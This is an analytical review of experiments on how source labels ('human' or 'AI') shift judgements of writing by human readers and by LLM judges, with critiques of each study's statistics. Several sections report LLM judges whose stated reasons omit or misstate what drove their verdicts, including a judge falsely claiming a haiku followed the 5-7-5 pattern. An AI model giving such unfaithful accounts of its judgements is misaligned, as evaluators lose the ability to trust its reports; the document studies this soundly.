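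Judges read a description of the style and the plain version of the story, then chose which of the two texts captured the style better. They were not choosing the text they enjoyed more. The 556 people came from an online research platform, and 98% of them had at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged five pairs under a single condition. The researchers also gave the task to 13 language models from eight companies, leaving out GPT-4 because it had written the machine texts. There were no ties, and these are the shares of comparisons that GPT-4's text won:

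| Condition | People | 13 models |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Open-label (true labels) | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Counterfactual (swapped labels) | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Counterfactual minus open-label | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Haverals and Martin report the last row as the bias. It is the difference between the true-label and swapped-label results, so the shift from the blind result in either direction is about half as large. For people, true labels lowered the win rate by 7.5 points and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. For the models, true labels lowered it by 19.6 points and swapped labels raised it by 14.7. The true-label shifts are the relevant ones for an evaluator deciding whether to reveal the true sources.

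The labels moved people towards the text labelled human in 25 of the 30 styles, so the effect does not come from just a handful of them. Treating each style as a single observation gives a plausible range of about 9 to 19 points for the full swap. The paper also ranks the styles by how far the labels moved people, with "Tactile" and "The rainbow" at the top. But only about 30 people judged each pair in each condition, and with samples that small, the styles would appear to differ about this much even if the labels had the same effect in all of them.

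The same caution applies to the lipogram, a text that must avoid the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt uses the letter nine times. Twelve of 31 people chose it when it had its true label, but 6 of 33 did when it appeared under Queneau's name. Haverals and Martin suggest that people applied the rule whatever the label, which is plausible, but the drop could be due to chance.

Differences between the texts often mattered much more than the labels. Without labels, people chose GPT-4's version of "Hesitation" 3% of the time and its version of "Logical analysis" 87% of the time. For "Logical analysis", the figure was 91% with true labels and 87% with swapped labels. A 7-point shift can change the overall result when two sources are nearly equal, as they were here. It would not have changed the result on AskDocs, where physicians lost almost 80% of their comparisons with ChatGPT.

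People who saw labels also decided faster, in about 90 seconds compared with 116 for the blind group. They may have relied on the label instead of reading everything.

### Queneau's name and plainer labels

One label in this experiment named Queneau and his translator and the other named GPT-4, so the labels differed in more than whether the writer was human. A reader who simply trusts a published author to write well would also have shifted towards preferring the text labelled human.

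Haverals and Martin tested other labels, but only on the models:

| Labels | Blind | True labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queneau (translated by Wright) / GPT-4 | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| "a human" / "an award-winning AI" | 49.5% | 41.0% | 60.6% | 19.6 points |
| "Human-authored" / "AI-authored" | 49.7% | 39.6% | 62.7% | 23.1 points |
| The same, with random variation in the models' output turned off | 50.5% | 37.4% | 61.2% | 23.8 points |

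The paper describes these effects as comparable in size to the original, but that overstates the similarity, since the plainer labels removed between 31% and 43% of the original effect. The bias remained even when the AI was labelled "award-winning", so Queneau's fame does not explain all of it. Most of the reduction came from the open-label condition. Queneau's name seems to have helped mainly when it was on his own text, perhaps because the book was in the models' training data and the label matched it.

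Nobody has tested the plainer labels on people, so we don't know how much of the 13.7-point effect on people comes from Queneau's reputation. If plainer labels reduced that effect in the same proportion as they did for models, 8 to 10 points would remain. The paper's finding that models are 2.5 times as susceptible as people has therefore been shown only for labels that name Queneau.

All 13 models chose a text more often when it was labelled as human-written, and the label affected each model's choices more than it affected people's on average. Haverals and Martin think this may be intrinsic to such models, but they tested models from 2025 and earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

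A second study tested whether the result depended on GPT-4's writing. In it, 14 models (the original 13 and GPT-4) each wrote all 30 exercises, producing 420 machine texts. Every model then judged each of these texts against Queneau's version under all three conditions. The machine texts won 54.5% of blind comparisons, 39.9% with true labels and 65.7% with swapped labels. The difference between true and swapped labels averaged 25.8 points, but it ranged from −6.7 to +70 points across pairs of judge and writer. It averaged 54.8 points when Cohere's Command R was the judge.

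### The same feature as a merit and a fault

The models had to explain their choices. Each model judged the same two texts both with true labels and with swapped labels, which gave Haverals and Martin 5,846 pairs of explanations to compare. In 32.5% of these pairs, the model switched to the other text when the labels changed, and its reasons usually changed too.

Queneau's science-fiction version, for example, is full of invented words such as "astrohelicoptering". When the versions were labelled correctly, Claude Sonnet 4 chose Queneau's and praised these words for creating a new world. When the labels were swapped, it chose GPT-4's version and described the same words as excessive and distracting.

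In another case, the judge's stated reason was false. Queneau's haiku, in Wright's translation, has the traditional pattern of five, seven and five syllables. Mistral Nemo's has four lines and does not follow the pattern. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Queneau's haiku under true labels without mentioning syllables. Under swapped labels, it chose Mistral Nemo's on the grounds that this haiku followed the 5-7-5 pattern more closely.

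To see how common such reversals were, the researchers had three language models code every explanation, after two people had tried out the coding scheme on 98 pairs. When a model used the same criterion in both explanations, these are the shares in which the criterion ended up supporting the other text:

| Criterion | Reversed |
|---|---|
| Vocabulary and sound | 31.4% |
| Keeping to a formal rule | 30.1% |
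| Fit with the genre | 28.6% |
| Natural or forced voice | 25.4% |
| Novelty | 13.1% |
| Clarity | 9.0% |

Between 85% and 97% of the reversals, depending on the criterion, favoured the text labelled as human-written. Judgments of clarity reversed least often, possibly because a confusing passage is hard to describe as clear whatever its label.

These reversals add little evidence of bias beyond the finding that a third of the choices changed, because the models chose first and their explanations mostly followed the choices. At least one criterion reversed in 96% of the cases where the choice changed, and in only about 1% of the cases where it stayed the same. The reversals are still a problem for anyone who checks an LLM judge by reading its reasons, because either explanation would look sensible on its own. The people in the experiment gave no reasons, so nobody knows whether they changed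 their criteria in the same way.

### Sixteen experiments on stories and poems

Most research on labels asks people to rate one text at a time instead of choosing between two. In early experiments of this kind, Raj, Berg and Seamans (*Art-ificial Intelligence*, 2023) found that disclosing AI authorship had no meaningful effect on ratings of short stories but lowered ratings of emotional first-person poems. They suggested that readers object when a machine writes something that seems distinctly human.

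Their much larger 2026 paper, *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, gives that explanation little support. It covers 16 experiments, and PsyPost's *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* reports a total of 27,491 participants. In the first 15 experiments, people read a poem or story by ChatGPT, and the researchers told them either that an AI had written it or that a person had. They called the person "a poet" in the first experiment and usually "a participant in a prior study" after that. An anonymous participant has no literary reputation, so these results avoid the problem with Queneau's name.

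Disclosing AI use in creative writing lowered readers' evaluations by 6.2% on average, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A text that would otherwise score 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 would lose about 0.3 points.

Raj and colleagues then tried to find out what makes this penalty larger or smaller:

| What they varied | Result |
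|---|---|
| First or third person, poetry or prose, emotional tone | No consistent difference |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller penalty for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Judging the text's artistry or its objective quality | No difference |
| Reading an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities first | No difference |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger penalty in one experiment, no difference in two repeats |
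| Saying that a person had used AI as a tool | About the same penalty as for AI alone |

A series this long is likely to produce a few significant differences by chance, and two of them did not replicate. Without the repeats, the paper might have concluded that people dislike AI more when it has a human name.

The last experiment used five human-written stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. Attributing them to AI lowered their appeal score by 0.393 points, and saying that a person had written them with AI lowered it by 0.390. Since the stories were all human-written, the penalty does not depend on readers noticing weak machine prose.

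The researchers think the main reason is authenticity. In every experiment that measured it, people found the text less authentic when they believed AI had written it. Once the researchers accounted for this, the label no longer had a significant effect on evaluations. That fits the idea that readers value a story partly as communication from another person. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the labels, and participants rated authenticity after seeing them. Someone who simply liked the story less might also have called it less authentic. In some of the experiments, accounting for perceived effort, humanness or liking of the author also removed the effect, so all these ratings may partly reflect the same general impression.

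The data run from March 2023 to June 2024, when chatbots were still new to many readers. Haverals and Martin still found the effect in an experiment they ran between April and June 2025. But no one seems to have repeated the same test over several years, so it is hard to tell whether the effect is shrinking.

### Better stories, worse label

Raj and colleagues mostly kept the true source the same and varied only the label. In a 2026 study in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues at Villanova University varied both. They gave each of 1,682 adults one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes. Each participant read a statement, sometimes false, saying whether a human or an AI had written the story, and rated how absorbing and how good it was.

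ChatGPT's stories scored higher than the human ones, but stories also scored higher when participants believed a human had written them. Talker News' *Did a robot write that?* (2026) is subtitled "Study suggests people prefer AI authors", which is nearly the reverse of the second finding.

Mehrotra (2026), in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, reports that readers also struggled to tell the AI stories from the human ones. If few readers recognised ChatGPT's stories, recognition can't have raised or lowered the scores much, and the difference in scores probably comes from the writing.

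The label effect is the more reliable of the two findings. Every story appeared under both labels, so differences in story quality could not favour either label. The source effect depends on only three human-written and three machine-written stories, so one dull human story could account for much of it, however many people read the stories. Six stories are far too few to support the claim in the title of TIME's *We Want to Love Human Storytelling, But AI Is Simply More Engaging* (2026).

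### Everyday questions

*Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* (2025) tested source labels on answers to 25 questions from the question-and-answer sites Quora and Stack Overflow. The questions included how to undo a change in the programming tool Git, what started the Second World War and which religion is right. Participants had to choose between a human answer and one from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro or Llama 3.1, shown side by side. About half saw true labels and the rest saw none.

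Without labels, people chose the human answer in 588 of 2,006 comparisons (29.3%). With labels, they chose it in 583 of 1,773 (32.9%). The models' win rate fell 3.6 points, from 70.7% to 67.1%. According to the paper's abstract, the preference for AI "diminishes significantly" once people know the source. This is true only in the statistical sense, since people who knew the source still chose the machine's answer about two-thirds of the time.

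Even the statistical claim is less certain than the paper suggests. The analysis calculates its margins of error by grouping participants by gender, but this method needs many groups and here there are three at most. Treating every choice as independent gives a margin of about 3 points either way, so the true drop could be anything from under 1 point to over 6. The real margin is probably a little wider, because most participants made several choices. The paper also concludes that labels affected men but not women, and affected people with programming skills more than others. Those findings use the same unsuitable method and need repeating before anyone relies on them.

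### Do readers mark machines down or people up?

When a text scores higher under a human label than under an AI label, readers may be penalising machines, rewarding people or doing both. In *Human Favoritism, Not AI Aversion* (2023), Yunhao Zhang and Renée Gosline argue that readers reward people rather than penalise machines. They had professional writers and GPT-4 produce advertisements and campaign messages, separately and with each other's help. Some participants knew the source of the texts they rated, and others did not.

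Compared with the unlabelled group, people rated a text higher when they knew that a human expert had written it, but knowing that AI was involved made little difference, as *Users Favor LLM-Generated Content* also recounts. The word "expert" alone might have raised the ratings, so Zhang and Gosline told some participants that competent creators had made everything they were about to read, without saying who had made what, and this did not raise the ratings.

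The 6.2% gap that Raj and colleagues call a penalty could just as well be a bonus for human authors. Their experiments cannot distinguish the two, because participants learned either that AI was involved or that a person had written the text, and there was no unlabelled group. If readers rewarded any human involvement, a story by a person using AI should have scored higher than one by AI alone, but it did not. Readers must either mark down any use of AI or reward only work that people do entirely by themselves.

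*Penalizing Transparency?* (2025), by Inyoung Cheong, Alicia Guo and colleagues, provides better evidence of a penalty. They asked 1,970 people to rate a human-written news article, varying the author's stated race and gender and whether a statement disclosed AI assistance. People rated the article lower with the disclosure, and the size of the drop did not depend significantly on the author's race or gender. The drop is relative to ratings of the same article under a person's name with no disclosure. However, the experiment used only one article, so the result may not apply to others.

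The evidence for a reward and the evidence for a penalty may be compatible, because readers who see no label still have some idea of who wrote the text. Suppose readers give a text 70 points if they are sure a person wrote it and 60 if they are sure a machine did. If they are unsure, their rating falls in between:

unlabelled rating = 60 + 10 × (the probability they give to a human author)

Readers of a news article under a person's name will probably assume that the person wrote it. If they put the probability at 90%, they rate the unlabeled article at 69 points. An AI label then lowers the rating by 9 points, and a human label raises it by only 1. Readers who suspect AI might put the probability of a human author at 20% and rate the unlabeled article at 62 points. An AI label then lowers their rating by 2 points, and a human label raises it by 8. Both groups prefer human writing by 10 points,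 but the preference looks mostly like a penalty for AI writing in the first group and mostly like a bonus for human writing in the second.

This could explain why researchers disagree, though no one has tested it directly. It depends on Zhang and Gosline's participants having suspected that AI was involved, which is uncertain for 2023. A good test would ask people in the unlabelled group who they thought wrote the text. If the explanation is right, AI labels will matter less as readers come to expect machine-written text, and a credible human label will become more valuable.

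### Creative and factual tasks

Haverals and Martin cite earlier research in which people trusted algorithms for objective forecasts but avoided them for subjective tasks. The experiments on labels provide only weak evidence of the same pattern in writing, where people would care more about who wrote a poem than about who explained black holes.

The fairest comparison is between the two pairwise experiments that tested preferences both without labels and with true ones. With true labels, the machine's win rate fell by 7.5 points for Queneau's exercises and by 3.6 points for everyday questions. The margins of error are about 4.5 and 3 points, so the two effects could be the same size. Queneau's reputation may also explain part of the difference between them.

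Raj and colleagues found that asking readers to judge objective quality instead of artistry did not change the penalty for the AI label, but the texts in that experiment were all fiction. They left a pilot that included non-fiction out of their main analysis, and adding it gave similar results. Michigan Ross states that AI triggers different psychological responses in creative writing than in other fields, which may be true, but these 16 experiments didn't test it.

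Labels can also have large effects outside fiction. In a study that included news summaries, Zhu and colleagues found that people favoured texts labelled human over those labelled AI by more than 30%, whether the labels were true or swapped. Sun and colleagues found that people trusted health answers more when the answers were labelled as human. The news article that scored lower when it disclosed AI assistance was also factual.

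### Where labels made little or no difference

In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Americans read AI-written arguments about public policies. One group saw a label attributing the text to an expert AI model, another saw a label attributing it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label, so the experiment could test whether either label made the arguments more or less persuasive. The arguments changed people's opinions by nearly the same amount in all three groups. More than nine in ten of the people who saw a label believed it, so doubt about the labels does not explain the result.

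Source labels may not change how much people will spend to read a story. Martin Abel and Reed Johnson had people read the first half of an AI-written story and varied whom they named as its author. To read the ending, participants could give up part of their pay or do a dull transcription task. People rated the story lower if they thought AI had written it, but were willing to spend as much money and time to finish it. In one experiment, Raj and colleagues let participants give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text, and the label had no significant effect on how many accepted. A choice about 10 cents may be too crude to detect a small effect, but both results suggest that labels affect how people rate a story more than what they will give up to read it.

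Source labels would still affect pairwise evaluations, because these record the kind of stated judgement that labels influence. But a lower rating under an AI label is poor evidence that people would stop using the product.

Some studies also find little or no effect on stated judgements. In *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023), participants found human and machine texts about equally competent and trustworthy, even when they knew that ChatGPT had written the machine texts. This conflicts with the finding on trust in health answers. The difference in topic may explain the conflict, since readers have more reason to be careful about medical advice, or attitudes may have changed after 2023.

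*The effect of source disclosure on evaluation of AI-generated messages* (2023) tested source labels on short health-promotion messages. The labels had a small but significant effect on ratings and no significant effect on rankings. These results are compatible because a slightly lower rating changes a message's rank only if the next message is rated almost as high. Similarly, a label that modestly lowers ratings may have little effect on a win rate if one side's answers are much better.

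The effect also varies between readers. People with more negative attitudes towards AI responded differently to the labels on the health messages. *LLM or Human?* cites work by Li and colleagues in which disclosing AI assistance lowered average ratings and made them more varied, because some readers became highly critical while others did not react. Raj and colleagues found no consistent link between people's tendency to penalise AI and their demographics or experience of AI tools, so an evaluator can't easily screen out judges who are likely to do so.

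Judges vary in how strongly they react to AI labels. This variation matters less in a study with hundreds of lay judges than in one with a small expert panel, where replacing one judge who reacts strongly could remove the whole effect.

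## Do LLM judges also respond to source labels?

LLM judges also respond to source labels, usually in the same direction as people. In most experiments they choose a text more often, or score it slightly higher, when its label names a human author. The effect ranges from 45 percentage points for one judge of short stories to nothing measurable for another judge of helpful answers. The judges' written reasons almost never mention the label, so an evaluator can't detect the effect by reading them.

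### The label-swap test

In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) had GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of texts from each of two public collections. ELI5 ("Explain Like I'm Five") holds long answers to Reddit users' questions, and LitBench holds short stories written in response to a prompt. Each model read the question or prompt and both texts, followed by two sentences labelling the texts' sources, such as "Response 1 was written by a human author." It returned the number of the text it judged better and a brief reason. The researchers then swapped the two labels and asked again, changing nothing else.

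As the paper describes the collections, people wrote all the texts, so the LLM label was always false. The test can therefore measure a label effect but not a source effect. These are the shares of pairs in which the judge chose the first text:

| Judge and texts | First text labelled human, second LLM | First text labelled LLM, second human | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, stories | 78% | 62% | 16 points |
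| Gemini 2.5 Flash, stories | 83% | 61% | 22 points |
| GPT-4o, answers | 45% | 41% | 4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answers | 56% | 50% | 6 points |

In the top row, a story with the human label won 78% of the time when it was shown first and 38% (100 − 62) when it was shown second. That averages 58%, against 42% for a story with the LLM label, again a gap of 16 points. GPT-4o chose the first story 70% of the time on average, perhaps because it favours that position or because the better stories happened to be there. The stories never changed places, so this tendency affects both conditions and largely cancels out of the shift.

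The shift is the effect of fully swapping the labels. Haverals and Martin's measure of bias is also based on a full swap, and it was 23 points for their 13 models with similarly plain labels.

Marioriyad and colleagues also used the labels EXPERT and UNKNOWN, and concluded that judges rank the four labels in the order EXPERT, HUMAN, LLM, UNKNOWN. The evidence for HUMAN over LLM on stories is good, but the evidence for the rest of the ranking is weaker. They tested EXPERT only against UNKNOWN, with GPT-4o on ELI5. Swapping those two labels moved verdicts by 18 points, compared with 7 for HUMAN and UNKNOWN, so the evidence for EXPERT over HUMAN is indirect. The evidence for LLM over UNKNOWN consists of shifts of 4 or 5 points. UNKNOWN also can't serve as a blind condition, because telling a judge that a text came from "an unknown source" may itself bias the judge against it.

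Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges. Swapping the human and LLM labels moved choices between stories by 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11 for Meta's Llama 3, 16 for GPT-4o, 25 for both Claude 3 Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen3, and 45 for Google's Gemma 3. On ELI5, the shift was 6 or 7 points for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3 and Llama 3. Nearly all of GPT-4o's results match those in the 2025 paper, so they are probably from the same runs and not a replication. The exception is the human–LLM shift on ELI5, which was 4 points in the 2025 paper and 6 in the 2026 paper.

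### What the verdict shift rate hides

Both papers define the "verdict shift rate" as the proportion of verdicts that flip when the labels are swapped, but they calculate it as the difference between the two columns in the table above. The 2026 paper's results for other labels confirm this, because some are negative and a proportion can't be negative.

The net difference can be much smaller than the share of verdicts that change. If swapping the labels made GPT-4o change its verdict on 16 of 100 pairs of stories, each time towards the human label, the net difference would be 16 points and 16% of the verdicts would have changed. If 28 verdicts flipped towards the human label and 12 towards the LLM label, the net difference would still be 16 points, but 40% of the verdicts would have changed. The net difference is the right measure of how far labels bias a win rate, but it can greatly understate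 how unstable the individual verdicts are.

Whether a small shift is statistically significant also depends on how many verdicts flipped the other way. The usual test for paired verdicts counts the flips in each direction and calculates how often a fair coin would split them at least this unevenly. By chance, four flips would all go the same way 12.5% of the time, and five would do so 6.25% of the time, so with 100 pairs, shifts of 3 to 5 points can't reach the usual 5% threshold. A 6-point shift reaches it only if no verdict flipped the other way, and a 7-point shift only if at most one did. The 16-point shift would reach it unless well over half of the verdicts had flipped.

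The gender labels in the 2026 paper give a rough idea of the noise. Swapping "male" and "female" moved verdicts by between −6 and +4 points, which Marioriyad and colleagues reasonably treat as no systematic effect. The shifts between human and LLM labels on ELI5 are hardly bigger. They all favour the human label, which is some evidence of a real effect, but weaker evidence than it seems because every judge saw the same pairs.

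### Reasons that leave out the label

In the 2025 experiment, the judges never mentioned a label in their reasons. In the 2026 experiment, each judge mentioned a source label in 0% to 2% of its reasons. The judges cited qualities such as clarity and completeness, even when changing only the label had changed their verdict.

The judges' failure to mention the label is less surprising than the papers suggest. The prompt asked for "a brief explanation of why this response is better", which invites remarks about the text. The judges also gave their verdict before their reason, as in Haverals and Martin's experiment, and nobody asked them whether the label had influenced them.

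Judges did mention some other labels. When the labels dated the texts to 1950 and 2025, Gemma 3 mentioned the date in 46% of its reasons on ELI5 and Qwen3 in 57%, and both favoured the newer text by more than 30 points. Gemma 3 mentioned the author's ethnicity in 25% of its reasons on ELI5 and Qwen3 in 46%, but swapping those labels moved their verdicts by 0 and −3 points respectively. Because a judge can use a label without mentioning it, and can mention one that makes no overall difference, swapping the labels is a much better way to check their effect than searching the reasons for them.

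### Trust in health answers

Sun and colleagues used 150 health questions with answers by human professionals for their two-by-two experiment. GPT-4o wrote a second answer to each question, matched in length and format. People and LLM judges rated one labelled answer at a time from 1 to 5 on items such as credibility and reliability. The trust score is the average of these ratings.

Forty people each read 12 answers in a laboratory while a device tracked their eyes. Their average trust scores were:

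| | Label: human | Label: AI | Both labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by professionals | 3.67 | 3.56 | 3.62 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 | 3.85 |
| Both sources | 3.80 | 3.67 | |

People trusted an answer 0.13 points more when it had a human label, but they trusted GPT-4o's answers 0.23 points more than the professionals'. With true labels, these effects would have partly offset each other, and GPT-4o would have led by only 0.11 points (3.78 against 3.67), about half its lead with balanced labels.

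The paper's main text and table report conflicting significance tests. The main text gives p < .001 for the label effect and p = .024 for the source effect, while the table gives p = .01 for the label and p < .001 for the source. The means are a better guide. Treating the 480 ratings as independent gives a margin of error of about 0.11 points for each effect, so both are probably real, but the label effect could be very small.

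All eight LLM judges, which included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, scored the same answers higher when they were labeled as human-written, and most of the differences were significant. The label affected their scores even though they used a detailed rubric of 13 criteria, including readability. Like the human participants, the judges also scored GPT-4o's answers higher than the professionals'.

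Sun and colleagues also tested a placebo source line containing only the meaningless word "[TAG]". Scores with the placebo were closer to those with the human label than to those with the AI label. This suggests that, for these models, the AI label lowers trust more than the human label raises it, but a single odd-looking placebo is weak evidence for a general conclusion.

### Attention and uncertainty inside the model

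To see what happens inside the judges, Sun and colleagues examined six models with downloadable weights. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. When it produces a rating, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, that affects how much information it takes from that token. The researchers divided the total attention on the label by the number of tokens in the label, did the same for the answer, and compared the two:

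log ratio = log (attention per label token / attention per answer token)

A log ratio above zero means that the average label token received more attention than the average answer token. This was true of every model and label, and the ratio was higher for the human label than for the AI label. The paper calls the models' attention "label-dominant", which is easy to misread because an answer can still receive more total attention than its label. For example, if a 10-token label receives 5% of the attention and a 250-token answer receives 50%, the average is 0.5% per label token and 0.2% per answer token. The log ratio is positive (0.92), although the answer as a whole receives ten times as much attention as the label.

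The other internal measure was uncertainty. Before giving a mark, the model assigns a probability *p* to each mark from 1 to 5, and entropy summarises how spread out these probabilities are:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

Entropy is 0 when the model is certain of one mark and 1.61 when all five are equally likely. It was higher under the AI label, which the paper takes as a sign of greater doubt. But the higher entropy may just reflect the lower ratings, in which case it doesn't explain them. Suppose a model is certain of a 4 under the human label, and the AI label lowers its average to 3.6. Its probabilities might then be 60% for a 4 and 40% for a 3, which would raise entropy from 0 to 0.67 because the new average lies between two marks.

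Sun and colleagues acknowledge that neither measure shows what caused the ratings. The placebo label often drew the most attention of the three from the models, yet its scores were close to those for the human label, so the amount of attention on a label does not determine its effect. Human participants looked at the label more when it said human and at the answer more when the label said AI, perhaps because they were checking the answer more carefully. That resembles the models' pattern, but looking at a word and giving a token a numerical weight are very different processes.

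Showing causation would require changing the internal signal, for example by copying the model's internal representation of the human label into a run with the AI label and checking whether the rating rises.

### Labels in filenames and metadata

Real evaluation software may reveal a source less openly than a sentence in the prompt does. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) tested whether a filename alone can change a judge's score. Three recent models, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, scored the writing quality of documents from 0 to 10. The text stayed the same while the filename in the prompt varied, for example between "Document_from_Sergey.md" and "Document_from_ChatGPT.md".

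Popov wrote all four documents in the first experiment. When the source label was an LLM's name rather than a neutral filename or the name Sergey, the average score fell by 0.09 points with GPT-6.1 Sol as judge and by 0.20 with Gemini 4 Argon, but rose by 0.12 with Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each judge scored each version 152 times, so the averages are very precise for these four documents, but they may not apply to others.

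The second experiment used 90 machine-written texts, and its results were more uniform. All three judges scored texts 0.11 to 0.13 points lower under an LLM's name than under a human name. For GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, the LLM's name lowered scores on all 30 writing assignments.

An advantage of a tenth of a point out of ten could matter in a close comparison. GPT-6.1 Sol's repeated scores for the same file of human-written text had a standard deviation of about 0.15, so the difference between two such scores has a standard deviation of about 0.21. If two texts are equally good, an advantage of 0.11 points would give the text with the human filename the higher score about 70% of the time, ignoring ties from rounding. If one text is half a point better, the filename would rarely change the outcome.

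Popov also found, more unusually, that a label's effect depends on the document. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored an overview of Welsh junior chess 0.77 points higher with a rival model's name in the filename than with a neutral filename, but scored a teaching assignment 0.11 points lower. In the second experiment, effects consistent across documents made up only about 18% of the label-related variance in Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores, versus about 63% for each of the other two judges. An average near zero can therefore hide large effects on particular texts, just as the verdict shift rate can hide opposite flips.

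The effect of a source label also seems to depend on how the document reaches the model. In a small side test, naming Claude in the filename raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's score for one document from 3.56 to 4.25 when the text was part of the prompt, but lowered it from 4.77 to 4.49 when the model opened an uploaded file. Evaluators should therefore test for label effects in the same software they will use for the evaluation.

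Agrawal and Mamidi (2026), in *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation*, studied a different kind of judge. Jev, Clef Flash and Perplexity Decider return a choice or score with probabilities and write no explanation. Each compared 1,500 pairs of texts per task, with a note above each text that described it as human-written or AI-written. Swapping the notes changed the probability of choosing a text by these amounts, in percentage points towards the human label:

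| Task | Jev | Clef Flash | Perplexity Decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funnier text | 7.0 | 3.6 | 9.0 |
| More helpful response | 3.4 | −0.2 | 3.8 |
| Better summary | 13.7 | 32.1 | 7.0 |

With 1,500 pairs, even the shifts of 3 to 4 points are well outside the margin of error. For Clef Flash on summaries, the swap changed the chosen text in 39.5% of pairs. Repeating the same question changed only 2.7% of its choices, so variation between runs explains very little of the effect.

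Labels do not always have the most influence on creative work. They shifted the judgments of Jev and Clef Flash most on summaries, which are not especially creative. Marioriyad and colleagues, however, found much larger shifts for stories than for factual answers, and Haverals and Martin also found large effects on literary texts. One possible explanation is that labels have more influence when a judge has trouble separating the two texts, whatever the genre.

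Labels mattered much less when the judges scored one text at a time. The difference between a human and an AI label was then at most 1.57 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The comparison isn't exact because the scoring tasks used different sets of texts. Still, the result fits the calculation from Popov's results, in which a small change in score could decide a close choice.

A source field can affect a judge even when it names no source. A note reading "Not provided" above both summaries lowered Jev's probability of choosing the original first summary by 4.7 points, compared with no note. An evaluator who wants a blind condition should remove the field altogether.

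### When the label suggests an opinion

In *Source framing triggers systematic bias in large language models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) asked four models to rate their agreement with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. The models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral. Their 192,000 ratings, from 0% to 100%, measure agreement with a statement, not how well it is written.

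Attributing a statement to a person or an LLM hardly changed how much the models agreed with it. In Germani and Spitale's preprint, attribution to an LLM lowered agreement, compared with no label, by 0.85 points out of 100 for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2. These models also agreed slightly less when the statement was attributed to "a person". For o3-mini, either label raised agreement by more than half a point. In the university's press release (AlphaGalileo, *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed*), Spitale interprets the results as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content". That is a strong description of an effect that was smaller than one point and did not appear in one of the four models, o3-mini.

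Nationality mattered much more. Attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international relations. In one case, DeepSeek gave 85% agreement to a statement supporting Taiwan's independence when it was attributed to "a person", and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China". In its explanation, it openly cited the label as a reason to expect the author to support the One-China principle. A label can therefore change a verdict because of what it implies about the content, even if the model has no general preference for one kind of author.

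### Newer judges and instructions to ignore the label

Recent models still respond to labels. Popov found effects in models from 2026, and Jev came out as recently as September 2026. It is much less clear whether the effects are shrinking. Popov's are smaller than those in a 2025 experiment by Muskan Saraf and colleagues, which Popov puts at about 12 percentage points, or 1.2 points on a ten-point scale. But that experiment stated the author in the prompt, which is a stronger hint than a filename. The pairwise shifts of 16 to 45 points on stories came from older models, and nobody seems to have repeated that test with current ones. The effects also vary widely between models of the same age, such as Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3.

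Telling a judge to ignore the label does not reliably work. In Agrawal and Mamidi's experiment, every labelled pair came with an instruction to judge "only each [TEXT] block for the requested quality" and a reminder that the source was separate, yet Clef Flash still shifted by 32 points on summaries. The shift might have been even larger without the instruction, but the experiment did not test that. An easy way to find out would be to give the same judge the same labelled pairs with and without the instruction.

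The press release on Germani and Spitale's study also recommends asking for scores on fixed criteria, to keep the model focused on the content. That may help, but Sun and colleagues' judges had fixed criteria and still responded to the labels. The release's other advice, to remove all information about the author and to compare results with and without that information, has better support.

### Where the bias might come from

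Sun and colleagues suggest that models learn from people to rely on source labels, both through human writing in their training data and through training on human preferences. The main evidence is that people's and models' judgements shift in the same direction. This makes the idea plausible, especially since complaints about machine-written text are common online. But similar behaviour can have different causes, and the two kinds of training are not equally likely to be responsible.

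Preference training seems a less likely origin for a preference for human labels than ordinary training text, in which people discuss authors, experts and chatbots by name. Typical preference data contains no source labels, so models have little opportunity to learn from it that a human label deserves a higher score. Zhu and colleagues see a risk that models may learn to sound human, but this would not obviously affect how a model treats an explicit label.

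A model might also be using the label as evidence. If much of the machine-written text in its training data was poor or contained invented facts, then "generated by an LLM" is a reason to expect errors, especially in a health answer that the judge can't check. DeepSeek's treatment of the Chinese author is a crude inference of this kind. Alternatively, the judge may infer from the label's presence that the evaluator expects it to count.

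Distrust of machines can't explain every label effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, score sets of story elements that models had picked from a fixed list. The elements were already written, so there was no writing style to recognise. Judges scored the same set 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale when it was labelled "your own selection" than when it was labelled "another language model", although both labels name a machine. The models may have learned from human writing that people favour their own work, which is different from learning to distrust AI.

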